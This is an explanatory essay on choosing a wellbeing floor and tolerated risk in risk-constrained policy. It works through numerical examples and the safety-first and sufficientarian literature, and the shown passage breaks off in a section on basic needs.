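# Setting a wellbeing floor for a policy: how the threshold of acceptable harm is chosen and who chooses it

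## What is a wellbeing floor, and what does it do in a policy?

A wellbeing floor is a level of wellbeing below which a person's situation counts as unacceptable under a policy. Governments and hospitals often face choices in which the option with the best average result leaves a few people very badly off. One way to choose is to consider only the options that keep everyone, or nearly everyone, at or above the floor, and pick the one with the greatest total benefit. A policy chosen this way is a risk-constrained policy.

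The procedure needs at least two numbers: the floor, f, and the tolerated risk, α, which is the largest probability of falling below the floor, or share of people below it, that the policy may allow. The rule does not determine either number, and a modest change in either can reverse the choice of policy. The idea comes from finance and operations research as well as moral philosophy, and is defined more exactly in the financial literature.

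### The rule and what it needs

In symbols, the planner's task is to

maximise E[w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ]

subject to Pr(wᵢ < f) ≤ α for every person i

where wᵢ is the wellbeing of person i under the policy, n is the number of people, E stands for the expected value (the average over possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities) and Pr for probability. Someone exactly at f is not below it. Where the results of a policy are certain but uneven, one can read Pr as the share of people below the floor, which is also the chance that a person picked at random is below it. A chance for each person and a share of the whole population are not always the same thing, and the difference matters when it comes to choosing α.

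Applying the formula requires choosing a measure of wellbeing, f, α, whose wellbeing counts, and the period over which to count it. Checking the constraint requires only a measure that shows whether a person is above or below f. Calculating the total requires one that also shows how large one person's gain is compared with another's loss. This is much harder, so a measure may be good enough for the constraint but useless for the total.

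### A worked example

Suppose that a planner has three policies to choose from for 1,000 people, and a scale of wellbeing from 0 to 10.

| Policy | Outcome | Mean | Share below 4 | Share below 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,000 people at 6 | 6.00 | 0% | 0% |
| B | 950 people at 8, 50 at 3 | 7.75 | 5% | 0% |
| C | 990 people at 7, 10 at 2 | 6.95 | 1% | 1% |

If the floor is 4 and the tolerated risk, α, is zero, only A is admissible. If α rises to 2%, C also becomes admissible, and the planner should choose it because its mean is higher than A's. At 5%, B just meets the limit and is chosen because it has the highest mean. B is also chosen if α returns to zero and the floor drops to 3, since the fifty unlucky people in B are then at the floor, not below it. The choice changes across these cases only because the floor and α change; the policies and the rule stay the same.

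A higher floor does not always favour the policy that looks safest. With f at 6.5, policy A leaves everybody below the floor, and a planner who tolerates a 2% risk chooses C again. At zero tolerance, no policy is admissible, so 6.5 is an infeasible floor, meaning that no available policy can meet it at the tolerated risk.

In the example, protecting more people lowers total wellbeing. Moving from B to C lowers it by 800 points (from 7,750 to 6,950) and leaves 40 fewer people below a floor of 4, a loss of 20 points for each of them. Moving from C to A lowers it by another 950 points and lifts the last ten people to the floor, a loss of 95 points for each. Economists call the benefit given up when a constraint tightens slightly its shadow price. The steps here are large, but it is common for protecting the last few people to require the largest loss per person.

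The choices of whom to count and over what period can matter as much as f and α. If the fifty people at 3 under B live in a neighbouring district that the planner doesn't count, B passes a floor of 4 even when the tolerated risk is zero. Or suppose the fifty are different people each year, so that over twenty years everyone has nineteen years at 8 and one at 3. If the planner assesses each year separately, B fails a floor of 4 at any tolerated risk under 5%. But each person averages 7.75 over the twenty years, so if the planner applies the floor to that average, B passes even when the tolerated risk is zero.

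The formula also uses only the headcount, the number or share of people below f, and ignores the shortfall, the distance between a person's wellbeing and the floor. If the ten unlucky people in C were at 0 instead of 2, the mean would drop only to 6.93, and a planner with f at 4 and α at 2% would still choose C. Ignoring the shortfall makes sense in some settings. *Portfolio selection with limited downside risk* (Jansen, 2000) suggests that where consumption would be too low for survival, it may be better to treat all returns under the survival threshold as equally risky. The case for ignoring the shortfall is weaker on a scale of wellbeing, where life at 3 is presumably a good deal better than life at 0.

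### Floors and loss limits

A floor concerns the level of wellbeing a person ends up with. But people often object to a policy because it made them worse off, even if they remain above the floor. A loss limit addresses that objection by capping how much worse off a policy may make someone compared with a baseline.

Both ideas fit into a definition of harm that Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *Quantifying Harm*, proposed. They start from a default utility, d, where utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person. An act harms someone only if it caused an outcome worse than the default and a different act would have led to a better one. The amount of harm is then

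max(0, min(d, u′) − u)

where u is the utility of what happened and u′ the utility of what would have happened otherwise. (If there are several alternatives, the one that gives the largest figure counts.) Their first illustration is a restaurant bill of $100 in a place where people customarily tip 20%. With utility equal to the tip divided by 100, the default is 0.2. A diner with $30 in her wallet does the waiter no harm with any tip of $20 or more, although $30 would be best for him. A diner with only $5 does no harm by giving all of it, and a harm of 0.04 by giving $1.

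A customary default is the same for everyone it applies to, so it works much like a floor. A default set at the person's present condition works as a loss limit instead. Beckers and colleagues give a medical case in which the two defaults lead to different treatments. Medication keeps a patient stable at a utility of 0.5. Surgery brings a full cure, at a utility of 1, but carries a small probability p of death, at 0. If the default is normal health, medication causes a harm of 0.5 and surgery an expected harm of p, so surgery is less harmful as long as p is under one half. If the patient has grown used to the medication and the default is 0.5, medication causes no harm and surgery an expected harm of 0.5p, so medication is less harmful however small the risk of death.

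A floor and a loss limit can give different results for the same policy. Suppose the floor is 4 on the 0 to 10 scale and the loss limit is 2 points. A policy that moves a well-off person from 9 to 5 meets the floor but exceeds the loss limit, because the person loses 4 points. Someone who is at 3 both before and after the policy loses nothing but is below the floor. The two rules can also differ for a whole population. If all 1,000 people in the worked example start at 2, none of the three policies makes anyone worse off, so a planner with only a loss limit can choose B. A planner with a floor of 4 and no tolerance for risk must choose A.

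A loss limit also needs a baseline, and a careless choice of baseline leads to strange results. Beckers and colleagues criticise a rival account of medical harm in which the baseline is what would happen without treatment. On that account, a doctor who treats nobody harms nobody. Harm in Beckers and colleagues' own sense depends on whether anyone could have done better, while being below a floor does not. The waiter with a $5 tip has suffered no harm in this sense, because there was no more money to give him, but he is still below the customary line.

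### Where the rule comes from

The oldest exact version is the "safety-first" principle for choosing an investment portfolio, which the economist A. D. Roy published in 1952. As Chiu, Wong and Li (2012) restate it in *Roy's Safety‐First Portfolio Principle in Financial Risk Management of Disastrous Events*, the investor minimises the probability of disaster, provided that expected final wealth is no lower than the disaster level. Telser (1955), in *Safety First and Hedging*, set a limit on the risk instead of minimising it, and in 1963 Shinji Kataoka maximised the threshold itself. *Safety First Programming* (Watts, Atwood and colleagues, 1989) sets out the three criteria together. The thresholds in these criteria are levels of income, but the criteria also apply to the worked example, with a floor of 4 and a tolerated risk of 2% wherever a criterion needs them.

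| Criterion | Fixed in advance | The chooser then | Choice in the example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roy | the floor | minimises the risk of falling below it | A |
| Kataoka | the tolerated risk | finds the highest floor that the risk allows | C |
| Telser | the floor and the tolerated risk | maximises the expected total | C |

The risk-constrained rule is Telser's criterion with wellbeing in place of income. Watts and colleagues show how much expected income rises when more risk is tolerated. With an income goal of $95,000, their model gives an expected income of $154,074 if no chance of missing the goal is allowed, $158,232 if a chance of up to 10% is allowed, and $161,088 if up to 20% is allowed. The first ten percentage points of tolerated risk add $4,158 to expected income, and the next ten add $2,856.

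Operations researchers arrived at the same form through industrial planning. *Chance-Constrained Programming*, by A. Charnes and W. W. Cooper (1959), introduced a method for planning over time under uncertainty and illustrated it with an industrial example. *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints* (Charnes and Cooper, 1963) describes the method's central device, which lets the planner violate a constraint with no more than a specified probability. A plan that had to meet every constraint in every possible circumstance might be enormously expensive, or might not exist.

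Arzac (1974), in *Utility Analysis of Chance-Constrained Portfolio Selection*, argued that no level of α is optimal in advance for the investor's version of the problem. He wrote the problem almost exactly as above, with wealth for wellbeing and a survival level for the floor, and added a tie-break that among equally good portfolios the investor takes the one with the lower probability of ruin. He objected that a fixed α allows no compensation, since no gain in expected wealth, however large, can make up for a risk slightly over the limit. This is lexical priority, where no gain in the second concern outweighs any loss in the first, and it conflicts with two axioms of standard utility theory.

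Arzac gave an example with two risky assets. If the investor tolerates less than a 35% chance of ruin, no mix of the two meets that limit. At 35% the best mix has an expected value of 0.89, at 55% it has 0.97, and at 75% it has 1.12. The 55% portfolio is a poor choice, because tossing a coin between the other two gives the same chance of ruin and an expected value of about 1.0. Arzac advised working out the best portfolio for every tolerated chance of ruin, α, and discarding the poor ones before choosing.

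An investor who cares only about expected wealth and the chance of ruin, and who accepts the axioms, must in effect subtract a fixed penalty whenever wealth ends below the survival level. A planner can do the same for policies. In the worked example, with a floor of 4, a planner who deducts less than 20 points for each person below it will choose B, one who deducts between 20 and 95 will choose C, and one who deducts more than 95 will choose A. These cutoffs are the per-person figures from earlier. The planner can therefore set a penalty instead of a tolerated risk, but still has to choose a number. *Continuation-Performance Decomposition in Dynamic Games with Irreversible Failure* (2026) makes the related observation that Roy's criterion and similar rules assume the agent prefers to put survival first, rather than deriving that priority.

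Economists have since applied the safety-first approach from portfolio choice to public policy. In *Risk-Adjusted Policy Learning and the Social Cost of Uncertainty*, Cerulli and Caracciolo (2025) assign each person or firm the treatment most likely to bring it up to a socially required threshold. When they applied this rule to subsidies for Italian arable farms, it produced lower overall welfare than assignment by expected benefit alone. They describe the difference as the social cost of insurance against uncertainty. In one of their simulations, the outcome averages 30 without treatment, with a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 10, and 75 with treatment, with a standard deviation of 65. With the threshold at zero, their rule treats nobody, because the outcome is more likely to reach the threshold without treatment.

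That verdict depends on setting the threshold at zero. Both outcomes follow a bell curve, so the chance of ending below zero is about 12% with treatment and about 0.1% without. If the threshold is 25 instead, treatment becomes the less risky option, with a 22% chance of falling short compared with 31% without it. Even with the threshold at zero, a risk-constrained planner could recommend treatment if α were, say, 15%, because the 12% risk is within that limit and the average outcome is 45 points higher.

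Philosophers have a separate argument for a floor. In 1987 Harry Frankfurt argued that what matters morally in the distribution of economic goods is that everyone should have enough, not that everyone should have the same. This is the founding claim of the family of views called sufficientarianism. The economist John Roemer later suggested that sufficientarianism could be understood as maximising the number of people who have enough, which has the same form as Roy's criterion but uses a number of people instead of a probability.

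### Other rules for the same choice

The simplest alternative to a floor is to maximise total wellbeing without any constraint, as utilitarians do, which in the example means choosing B. The corresponding rule for individuals is to choose the act with the highest expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives as the slogan of expected utility theory. Another alternative, maximin, is to make the worst-off person as well off as possible. This leads to A, where the worst-off person is at 6, compared with 3 in B and 2 in C.

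Prioritarianism is the view that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is, with no special threshold anywhere on the scale. Whether a prioritarian chooses A or B depends on how steeply the weights rise towards the bottom. One who adds up the square roots of people's wellbeing (w) will choose B, and one who uses a much steeper curve, such as minimising the sum of 1/w⁴, will choose A. Prioritarians therefore also have to choose a number, but it sets this steepness rather than a cut-off. With a floor of 4, lifting someone from 3.9 to 4.1 reduces the headcount below the floor by one, while lifting someone from 1 to 3.9 leaves it unchanged. A prioritarian would count the second as much the greater benefit.

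## Why draw a line instead of giving more weight to the worse off?

Prioritarians can favour the badly off without drawing a line, so anyone who wants a floor has to explain what the line adds. The best-known explanations come from Harry Frankfurt, Roger Crisp and Liam Shields, and they support different kinds of line.

### The case for a line

*How Thresholds Matter* (Axelsen and Shields, 2025) quotes Frankfurt's example of a medicine in short supply. Ten people each need five units to live, but there are only forty units. If everyone gets four, all ten die, whereas giving five each to eight people saves eight lives. Frankfurt concluded that one response to scarcity is to maximise the number of people who have enough. In *On Inequality* he added that if everyone had enough money, it would be of no special concern whether some had more than others.

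The medicine example is a good argument against equal shares but a weak one for a line in wellbeing. Four units of the medicine do a patient no more good than none, so a utilitarian or a prioritarian would save the eight as well. Knight (2021), in *Enough is too much*, makes the same point about painkillers. If people need 100 pills to be free of severe pain and any further pills are only decorative, the hundredth pill is important on every credible theory. A line in wellbeing has to matter beyond the good that people get from crossing it.

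Crisp (2003), in *Equality, Priority, and Compassion*, argued that a principle of sufficiency in wellbeing should replace the priority principle. He objected that prioritarians add up benefits all the way to the top of the scale, so enough tiny benefits to very well-off people can justify a huge cost to the worst off. For example, a prioritarian might add up the square roots of people's wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 10. One person's fall from 4 to 1 then lowers the sum by 1, while a gain of a hundredth of a point for someone at 9 raises it by about 0.00167, so 601 such gains outweigh the fall. However steep the prioritarian's curve, some number of these gains is enough, though a steeper curve requires more. Minimising the sum of 1/w⁴, where w is each person's wellbeing, requires about one and a half million.

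Crisp avoids this result by giving absolute priority to benefits for people below a line. He sets the line at the point where an impartial spectator would stop feeling compassion. Below the line, benefits matter more the worse off the recipient is.

Shields defends a milder line. In the formulation Knight quotes, the weight of our reasons to benefit someone changes at a different rate once the person has enough. Suppose the weight on a small benefit is 10 for someone at 0 and drops by 1 for each point of wellbeing until it reaches 6 at a floor of 4. Above the floor it drops by only a tenth per point. A planner using these weights behaves much like a prioritarian with a kink in the curve, and gives nobody absolute priority. Benbaji, in *Sufficiency or Priority?*, similarly describes a level of wellbeing below which people must get "at least some priority". A mild line is easier to defend than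 Crisp's, but it is still open to his argument, since enough tiny gains at the top can still outweigh a large loss at the bottom.

### Whom to help when not everyone can reach the line

The first objection concerns people who are all below the floor. Suppose that four people are at 1, 3, 3 and 3, the floor is 4, and a planner has 3 points of wellbeing to give out. What the planner should do depends on how he or she measures the problem. In 1984 the economists James Foster, Joel Greer and Erik Thorbecke proposed a family of poverty measures that covers the main possibilities. With wellbeing in place of income, it is

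Pₖ = (1/n) × Σ ((f − wᵢ)/f)ᵏ, adding only over people with wᵢ < f

where n is the whole population and k is a number that the user picks. With k at 0, everyone below the floor counts as 1 and the measure is the headcount, expressed as a share. With k at 1 it is the average shortfall as a fraction of the floor. With k at 2 the shortfalls are squared, so a person 3 points below counts nine times as much as a person 1 point below. The table leaves out the division by n and f, which doesn't affect the order.

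| Who gets the 3 points | Result | Headcount | Summed shortfall | Squared shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 1, 3, 3, 3 | 4 | 6 | 12 |
| The three people at 3 | 1, 4, 4, 4 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| The person at 1 | 4, 3, 3, 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| All four, until they are level | 3.25 each | 4 | 3 | 2.25 |

A planner who minimises the headcount, the number of people below the floor, lifts the three people at 3 and leaves the worst-off person at 1. One who minimises the summed shortfall has no preference, since every point given to someone below the floor reduces the sum by one. One who minimises the summed squared shortfall helps the person at 1 first. François Bourguignon and Gary Fields showed in 1990 that this pattern is general. To minimise the headcount, a budget should go first to the people just under the floor, and then to those further down until the money runs out. If shortfalls are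 raised to a power above 1 before they are summed, the poorest should get the money first.

Minimising the headcount can justify taking from the worst off. If the planner moves one point from the person at 1 to someone at 3, the result is 0, 4, 3 and 3, and the headcount falls from four to three. *Sufficientarianism* (Alcantud, Mariotti and Veneziani, 2022) gives a similar case on a scale from 0 to 1 with the line at one half. A planner who minimises the headcount prefers two people at 5/8 and 0 to the same two at 3/8 and 1/4. This preference violates the Pigou–Dalton principle, a standard requirement in welfare economics that a transfer from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if it doesn't reverse their positions.

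Frankfurt's answer was that moving people closer to the line without getting them over it might not help them at all. That is true of his example of medicine, and of battlefield triage, where doctors treat the soldiers who can soon fight again before those with the worst wounds. But on a scale of wellbeing, a person at 3 is by definition better off than a person at 1, even if both are below the line.

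Most sufficientarians have therefore given up the headcount. Knight describes the standard view today as giving people enough, or as close to enough as possible, and Crisp and Robert Huseby both favour those furthest below the threshold. This meets the objection but weakens the original idea somewhat. If points are divisible, bringing all four people to 3.25 gives the smallest squared shortfall but leaves nobody with enough. The risk-constrained rule is still a headcount rule. With a floor of 4 and a tolerated risk of 25%, the only admissible way to allocate the 3 points is to leave one person at 1. A planner who finds this unacceptable can limit the average or squared shortfall instead, but that will be harder to explain to the public than a limit on the share of people below the floor.

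### What happens above the line

The second objection concerns people who already have enough. Suppose one policy puts half the population at 4 and half at 10, while another puts everyone at 6.9. Both meet a floor of 4, and a planner following the risk-constrained rule picks the first because its mean is higher, at 7.

Paula Casal objected in 2007 to this indifference to inequality among people who have enough. In an example that Axelsen and Shields quote, a hospital has given every patient enough medicine, food and comfort when it receives a lavish donation of guest rooms, delicious meals and films. If the administrators arbitrarily give all of it to a few patients, they act unfairly, even though everyone has enough. Casal also thinks that the wealthiest should give most after a tsunami, and that progressive taxes are better than regressive ones even when both leave everyone with enough.

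Crisp accepts the indifference and defends it with his best-known example, Beverly Hills, in which one can give fine wine either to 10 rich people or to 10,000 super-rich people, and each recipient gains two points. At least one form of prioritarianism favours the 10, which Crisp finds absurd. Temkin (2003), in *Egalitarianism Defended*, disputed the example. Knight reports his objections that people with very different amounts of money may have equal wellbeing, and that readers who picture rich people in a world of extreme poverty may feel that neither group is due any wine. Crisp (2003), in *Egalitarianism and Compassion*, replied that the figures stood for wellbeing and that the example was meant to isolate the relevant factors, not to describe our world. Knight instead imagines a world of only two people, at 999 and 1,000, who are the best-off people ever to have lived. He thinks there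 is still slightly more reason to help the one at 999, and more again if she is behind only because someone discriminated against her. Both sides rely mostly on intuition about such cases.

A planner doesn't have to settle that dispute, because they can keep the floor and also care about distribution above it. Among the policies that meet the floor, the planner can maximise a prioritarian sum instead of the plain total. In the example with means of 7 and 6.9, adding up square roots reverses the choice, and everyone ends up at 6.9. Knight agrees that sufficientarians who apply equality or priority above the line escape Casal's objection.

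Axelsen and Shields suggest a different reply, which depends on what the threshold is for. It may be a demand of justice, which tells us how to weigh competing claims, or a bound of justice, which settles whether something is a claim of justice at all. For example, nobody can demand that the state provide them with a best friend, however much they would gain, because that request falls outside the bounds of justice. If having enough is a bound, then Casal's patients have no claim of justice to the films and meals, and it is irrelevant that another theory would share them out more evenly.

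Axelsen and Shields illustrate the idea that a good can stop being valuable above a certain amount with vitamin K, supposing that nobody benefits from more than 100 units. Someone with 99 units has a complaint, but someone with 100 has none against someone with 200. If there is a shortage, it doesn't matter which of the people with a surplus gives some up. Few things that matter to justice are like this, because extra resources can keep improving people's health and security even at high levels. Axelsen and Shields see more promise in the idea that justice itself has a limit, as when Martha Nussbaum ties it to the capabilities a person needs to flourish. They also consider deliberately narrowing the word "justice" so that it keeps its critical force against serious deprivation, but concede that this needs a further argument for why disadvantages below the line matter more.

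The floor in a risk-constrained policy is a demand, because the planner still counts gains above it. If it were a bound, people above it could not claim more as a matter of justice, and the planner would need some other reason to maximise the total. A government could use both kinds of threshold at different levels, but it would need a separate argument for each.

### How much the floor may cost

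Knight's objection is that strict sufficientarianism demands too much. He sets the line at 100 and compares pairs of outcomes.

| What is at stake | Someone at 99 | Nobody below 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the benefit | one person at 200, one at 99 | both at 100 |
| Number who benefit | ten people at 200, one at 99 | all eleven at 100 |
| Responsibility and desert | hard workers at 200, idlers at 99 | hard workers at 100, idlers at 200 |
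| Fairness above the line | 200, 200 and 99 | 300, 100 and 100 |

If getting people to the line has lexical priority, a planner must choose the right-hand outcome in every row. In the second row, this holds even if the ten people become ten billion. In the third, Knight stipulates that both groups had the same abilities and that the idlers deserve 90. The last row, which Knight added to the literature, undermines the easy reply to Casal. A planner who cares about equality above the line must still accept 300, 100 and 100, because reaching the line takes priority over equality.

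Crisp would answer that only nontrivial benefits have absolute priority, and that the step from 99 to 100 is trivial. Knight replies that the difference between a trivial and a nontrivial benefit may be tiny. A benefit with almost no weight would then outweigh any gain above the line if it were made very slightly larger.

Knight himself suggests weighted sufficientarianism, which gives extra but limited weight to getting people to the line. The weight is hard to choose. Suppose each unit below the line counts 101 times as much as a unit above it. The first outcome in the top row then scores 199 × 101 + 100 = 20,199, and the second scores 200 × 101 = 20,200, so the planner still gives up 100 units above the line to gain one below it. At any weight under 100, the choice reverses. A full theory of this kind needs a prioritarian curve, a line, and a figure for how much reaching the line matters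 compared with the curve. As Knight admits, prioritarians need only the curve. A planner who uses the fixed penalty for each person below the floor, instead of a tolerated risk, is applying a simple version of the same idea.

Giving up absolute priority also means that many small gains can again outweigh a large loss, which was Crisp's original worry. Knight thinks this is sometimes right. He imagines an airport that can either overhaul a shabby terminal at no risk of serious injury or replace it. A new terminal would give ten million passengers a year shorter queues and nicer surroundings, but building it would probably cause a handful of serious injuries. Knight would build it. The usual counterexample is a man suffering electric shocks in a television transmitter room, whom we can help only by interrupting the World Cup final for a huge audience. Most people would help him. Knight, following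 Iwao Hirose, thinks we judge the cases differently partly because we can identify the man but not the future builders. But the man is also certain to suffer, while each builder is only at risk, so the airport case is weaker evidence about certain harms than Knight suggests.

The tolerated risk, α, softens the floor in a different way, by allowing a limited share of people to fall below it. With α at 10%, a planner may choose the outcome with ten people at 200 and one at 99, since one person in eleven is about 9%. But Knight's cases are persuasive because the shortfall is so small, and α limits how many people fall below the floor regardless of how far they fall.

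### Why strict priority leads to sudden reversals

Economists have worked out what absolute priority implies by stating it as an axiom and deriving the rankings that satisfy it. Bossert, Cato and Kamaga (2021), in *Thresholds, critical levels, and generalized sufficientarian principles*, formulate it in two parts. If one distribution is better for the people below the line, it is better overall, whatever happens to everyone else. If two distributions are equally good below the line, the people at or above it decide. The simplest rankings that fit their scheme use an increasing, concave function g, such as the square root, and work in two steps:

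1. Add up g(wᵢ) − g(f) for everyone below f, and prefer the distribution with the higher sum.
2. If these sums are equal, do the same for everyone at or above f.

With square roots and a floor of 4, the first step gives −1 for the result (1, 4, 4, 4) and about −0.80 for (4, 3, 3, 3), so the planner helps the worst-off person. The ranking therefore avoids the kind of upward transfers that the headcount allows. The general version allows subtracting a constant larger than g(f) for each person below the line. As the constant grows, the number of people below the line increasingly dominates, and the ranking approaches Frankfurt's.

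The ranking always jumps at the line. Between (4, 4) and (3.99, 10) for the same two people, the planner must prefer (4, 4), because it leaves nobody below the line. But if the first person's 3.99 rises to 4, the planner must prefer (4, 10), which is better for one person and worse for nobody. A hundredth of a point for the first person reverses the choice, even though the second person has 6 points at stake. Replacing 3.99 with 3.9999 or changing g does not remove the jump. Bossert and colleagues therefore require continuity only among distributions where everyone is below the line and, separately, among those where everyone is at or above it.

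In *Welfarism and continuity in ethical theory*, Cato and Chung (2025) explain why the jump matters. A ranking is continuous if, whenever outcome A is better than outcome B, A is also better than every outcome close enough to B. They defend continuity mainly as protection against error, since nobody can measure wellbeing precisely. If a measure is accurate only to within a tenth of a point, a planner can't tell 3.99 from 4, so the choice between (4, 4) and the alternative depends on measurement error.

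Ben Davies replies that an ethical view should be continuous in everything that matters ethically, which may include more than wellbeing. Two outcomes could differ slightly in wellbeing but greatly in some other respect that matters. Cato and Chung agree that one can accept continuity without believing that only wellbeing matters. But Davies's reply helps a planner only if something important, such as a person's independence, changes abruptly at the floor. Lasse Nielsen replies that critics use "empty numbers" that misrepresent the values behind the line, and that these values may have a natural limit. That is also a claim about what the scale measures, and it has to be shown for the scale in question.

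Cato and Chung compare sufficientarianism with prospect utilitarianism, which Chung proposed in 2017. Like ordinary utilitarianism, it adds up people's utilities, but it borrows the shape of each person's utility curve from prospect theory, Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's account of how people value gains and losses. Utility is zero when a person has just enough resources. Above that point, each extra unit adds less than the one before. Below it, the curve is steeper, and each unit adds more as the person gets closer to having enough. When there isn't enough for everyone, concentrating resources on getting some people to the threshold therefore produces more total utility. This gives Frankfurt's answer in the medicine case without any jump in the ranking, but it also brings back upward transfers. If the four people at 1, 3, 3 and 3 were short of resources, any curve of this shape would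 favour the three at 3.

A planner can also keep the line but reduce the jump by giving up absolute priority. A fixed penalty for each person below the floor still produces a jump, but one of a known size. With a penalty of 5 points, for example, the planner would prefer (3.99, 10), which scores 8.99, to (4, 4), which scores 8. A penalty proportional to the shortfall produces no jump.

A result about the headcount shows how much information a strict line can discard. Alcantud and colleagues prove that, for wellbeing on a scale from 0 to 1, the headcount rule is the only complete and consistent ranking that satisfies four axioms. Two are standard: raising people's wellbeing never makes things worse, and people whose wellbeing is the same in both options don't affect the choice between them. The third says that, for some level of wellbeing, having everyone at that level is better than having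 one person below it and the rest at any other common level. The fourth is the most contentious. It says that if one distribution is better than another, raising a person to the maximum in the better one can't make it the worse of the two, whatever happens to that person in the other. A utilitarian prefers (0.9, 0.2) to (0.1, 0.6), and also prefers (0.95, 0.6) to (1, 0.2). The fourth axiom rules out holding both preferences, even though the first person is only 0.05 better off in (1, 0.2) than in (0.95, 0.6).

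Chambers and Ye (2023), in *Haves and Have-Nots*, derive the headcount without assuming a threshold. Under their main axiom, if everyone starts with the same consumption and a change to Alice's makes society worse off, no change to Bob's can then improve matters. They also assume that it doesn't matter which person has which level of consumption, and that people unaffected by a change don't affect the comparison. Suppose there were three levels of consumption, good, middling and bad. Start with Alice and Bob both at middling and move Alice to bad. By the main axiom, moving Bob up to good is then no improvement. But it must be an improvement, because good is better than middling and Alice is at bad either way. This contradiction rules out more than two levels, enough and not enough. A planner who wants to distinguish more degrees of wellbeing must either allow some compensation between people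 or give up one of the other assumptions.

*Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings* (Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci, 2026) separates two questions that these rankings combine: who has enough, and which distribution is better. It starts with a rule that grades each person 1 (enough) or 0 (not enough). Such a rule is equivalent to a threshold, or a set of alternative thresholds for different combinations of capabilities, if it meets three conditions. Higher levels never lower a person's grade, the grade doesn't depend on how others are doing, and the same standard applies to everyone. These conditions are much easier to accept than absolute priority. The grades alone don't determine whom to help first. A government could count the people graded 0, add up their distances from the threshold, or reduce the largest distance first, and in the four-person case the last method favours the person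 at level 1. It could therefore use a floor to report who is badly off and spend its budget according to some other principle.

### Whether the line matters in itself

The objections so far don't rule out a mild, weighted line. In *What is the Point of Sufficiency?*, Segall asks whether even that line has a foundation. He challenges the claim that crossing a line makes an outcome better in itself, and looks for a value that could explain why it would.

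The benefit to the person who crosses the line can't explain why crossing it matters. Sufficientarians would give a spoonful of caviar to a hungry homeless person rather than a wealthy connoisseur, even if both would get the same pleasure from it. The benefit to others can't explain it either. With the line at 20, sufficientarians prefer two people at wellbeing levels of 21 and 22 to the same two at 19 and 25, although the total is lower and the better-off person loses. Nor can the virtue of helping the needy explain it, because someone who escapes poverty by striking gold also crosses the line without anyone having shown compassion.

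Sufficientarians may even have to prefer an option that is better for nobody. In Segall's example, a patient named Bob can have a treatment that leaves him at a wellbeing level of 21 for certain, or one that leaves him at 19 or 30 with equal chances. The second looks better for Bob, with an average of 24.5, but someone who gives absolute priority to benefits below 20 must choose the first for him. Segall acknowledges that egalitarians and prioritarians face similar cases, but they can appeal to the value of equality or to the greater importance of helping the worse off. He finds no comparable value that would justify the line. Priority for the worse off supports prioritarianism, which needs no line, and anyone who appeals to fairness has to explain why fairness should depend on that particular level.

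Segall limits his conclusion to the goodness of outcomes and leaves open whether people are owed a certain level of wellbeing as a matter of justice. Crisp moved towards an appeal to justice when he told Temkin that he meant a modified compassion that tracks just claims. Segall objects that compassion then adds nothing to the just claims. This objection is less damaging to a public policy than to a theory of value, because a government that owes its citizens some minimum has a reason to honour it whether or not the minimum marks a natural break in the value of their lives.

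A prioritarian can also accept a floor because officials can check it with a cruder measure of wellbeing than a prioritarian formula needs. But a prioritarian who accepts it on these grounds has no reason to give it lexical priority, and should be willing to move or suspend it when letting a few people fall slightly below it would prevent a much larger loss for others.

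## What could justify one level of floor over another?

A planner who accepts a floor, whether for justice or convenience, still has to decide how high to set it. Philosophers have proposed justifications for levels ranging from the edge of unbearable suffering to contentment. A good justification would explain both why being below the line is so bad and why it matters much less how far above it someone is, but few of the proposals do both. They are presented here roughly from lowest to highest, though the order of neighbouring ones is open to dispute because they don't all measure the same thing.

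### Unbearable suffering and lives barely worth living

The lowest floor comes from lexical-threshold negative utilitarianism, which holds that happiness can make up for ordinary suffering, but no amount of happiness can outweigh suffering that is severe enough. The floor is the point where suffering becomes that severe. Negative utilitarians of all kinds start from the thought that pain is more than a lack of pleasure. *The Doctrine of Sufficiency* (Benbaji, 2005) quotes Karl Popper's version, that there is "no symmetry between suffering and happiness".

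A floor set at agony has a very strong claim to priority, since almost everyone agrees that someone in agony should come first. But it protects few people. A man who is hungry, illiterate and out of work may never be in agony, so he is above the floor. Strict priority is also unworkable when policies carry risk. Every new road brings some small chance that somebody will die in agony, so a planner who gave absolute priority to preventing agony could never build one just to shorten journeys. The planner could set the tolerated risk, α, slightly above zero, but that means accepting a small risk of agony in exchange for shorter journeys, which strict priority forbids.

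A slightly higher floor is a life barely worth living, in which the good only just outweighs the bad for the person who lives it. Nobody has to choose this level, because it is the natural zero of a scale of wellbeing. Benbaji uses it as one of several thresholds. In one of his examples, Alice is seriously ill and has five very painful years left. She loves her family and likes her job, so her life is worth living, but she is still very badly off. A floor at zero would count her as having enough, so it is too low to be the only threshold.

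The two floors also apply to different stretches of time. Benbaji thinks it more important to relieve the severe pain of someone whose life is good overall than to give a tiny pleasure to someone whose life is bad. A floor for suffering therefore has to cover short periods, while whether a life is worth living is usually a question about the whole life.

### Basic needs

A floor of basic needs is set at what the human body requires. Nickel, in *Poverty and rights*, quotes Henry Shue's list of subsistence goods: unpolluted air and water, adequate food, clothing and shelter, and minimal preventive health care. Officials can check whether people have most of these goods without asking how happy they are. The needs are also obviously urgent, since people who lack these goods fall ill or die.

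To set a floor at "adequate" provision, a planner has to ask what it must be adequate for, because food that keeps people alive may leave them too weak to work. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Minimum* concerns the resources people need for a minimally decent life "in their society", which is a higher standard than survival and rises as the society gets richer. A floor based only on biological needs would miss people who are well fed and housed but cannot read or vote.

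Benbaji uses needs to argue that there must be a line between good and bad lives. Many people accept that one person's need should come before another's mere want, but this can't be true of every need. Bill Gates needs a private jet if he wants to fly around the world at a moment's notice, and someone may lack a vitamin without being any worse off. Benbaji concludes that a need has this priority only if the person would become badly off without it. Anyone who gives priority to needs therefore already relies on a line below which people are badly off.

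That is a reasonable argument that a line exists, but a planner can't use it to decide where to put the line. The planner would have to know who counts as badly off before working out which needs matter, and Benbaji himself says we don't yet know exactly where the line is. His test also seems to let in some strange needs. He considers Ronald Dworkin's character Louis, who requires ancient claret and plovers' eggs, which seem to count as needs if Louis would really be wretched without them.

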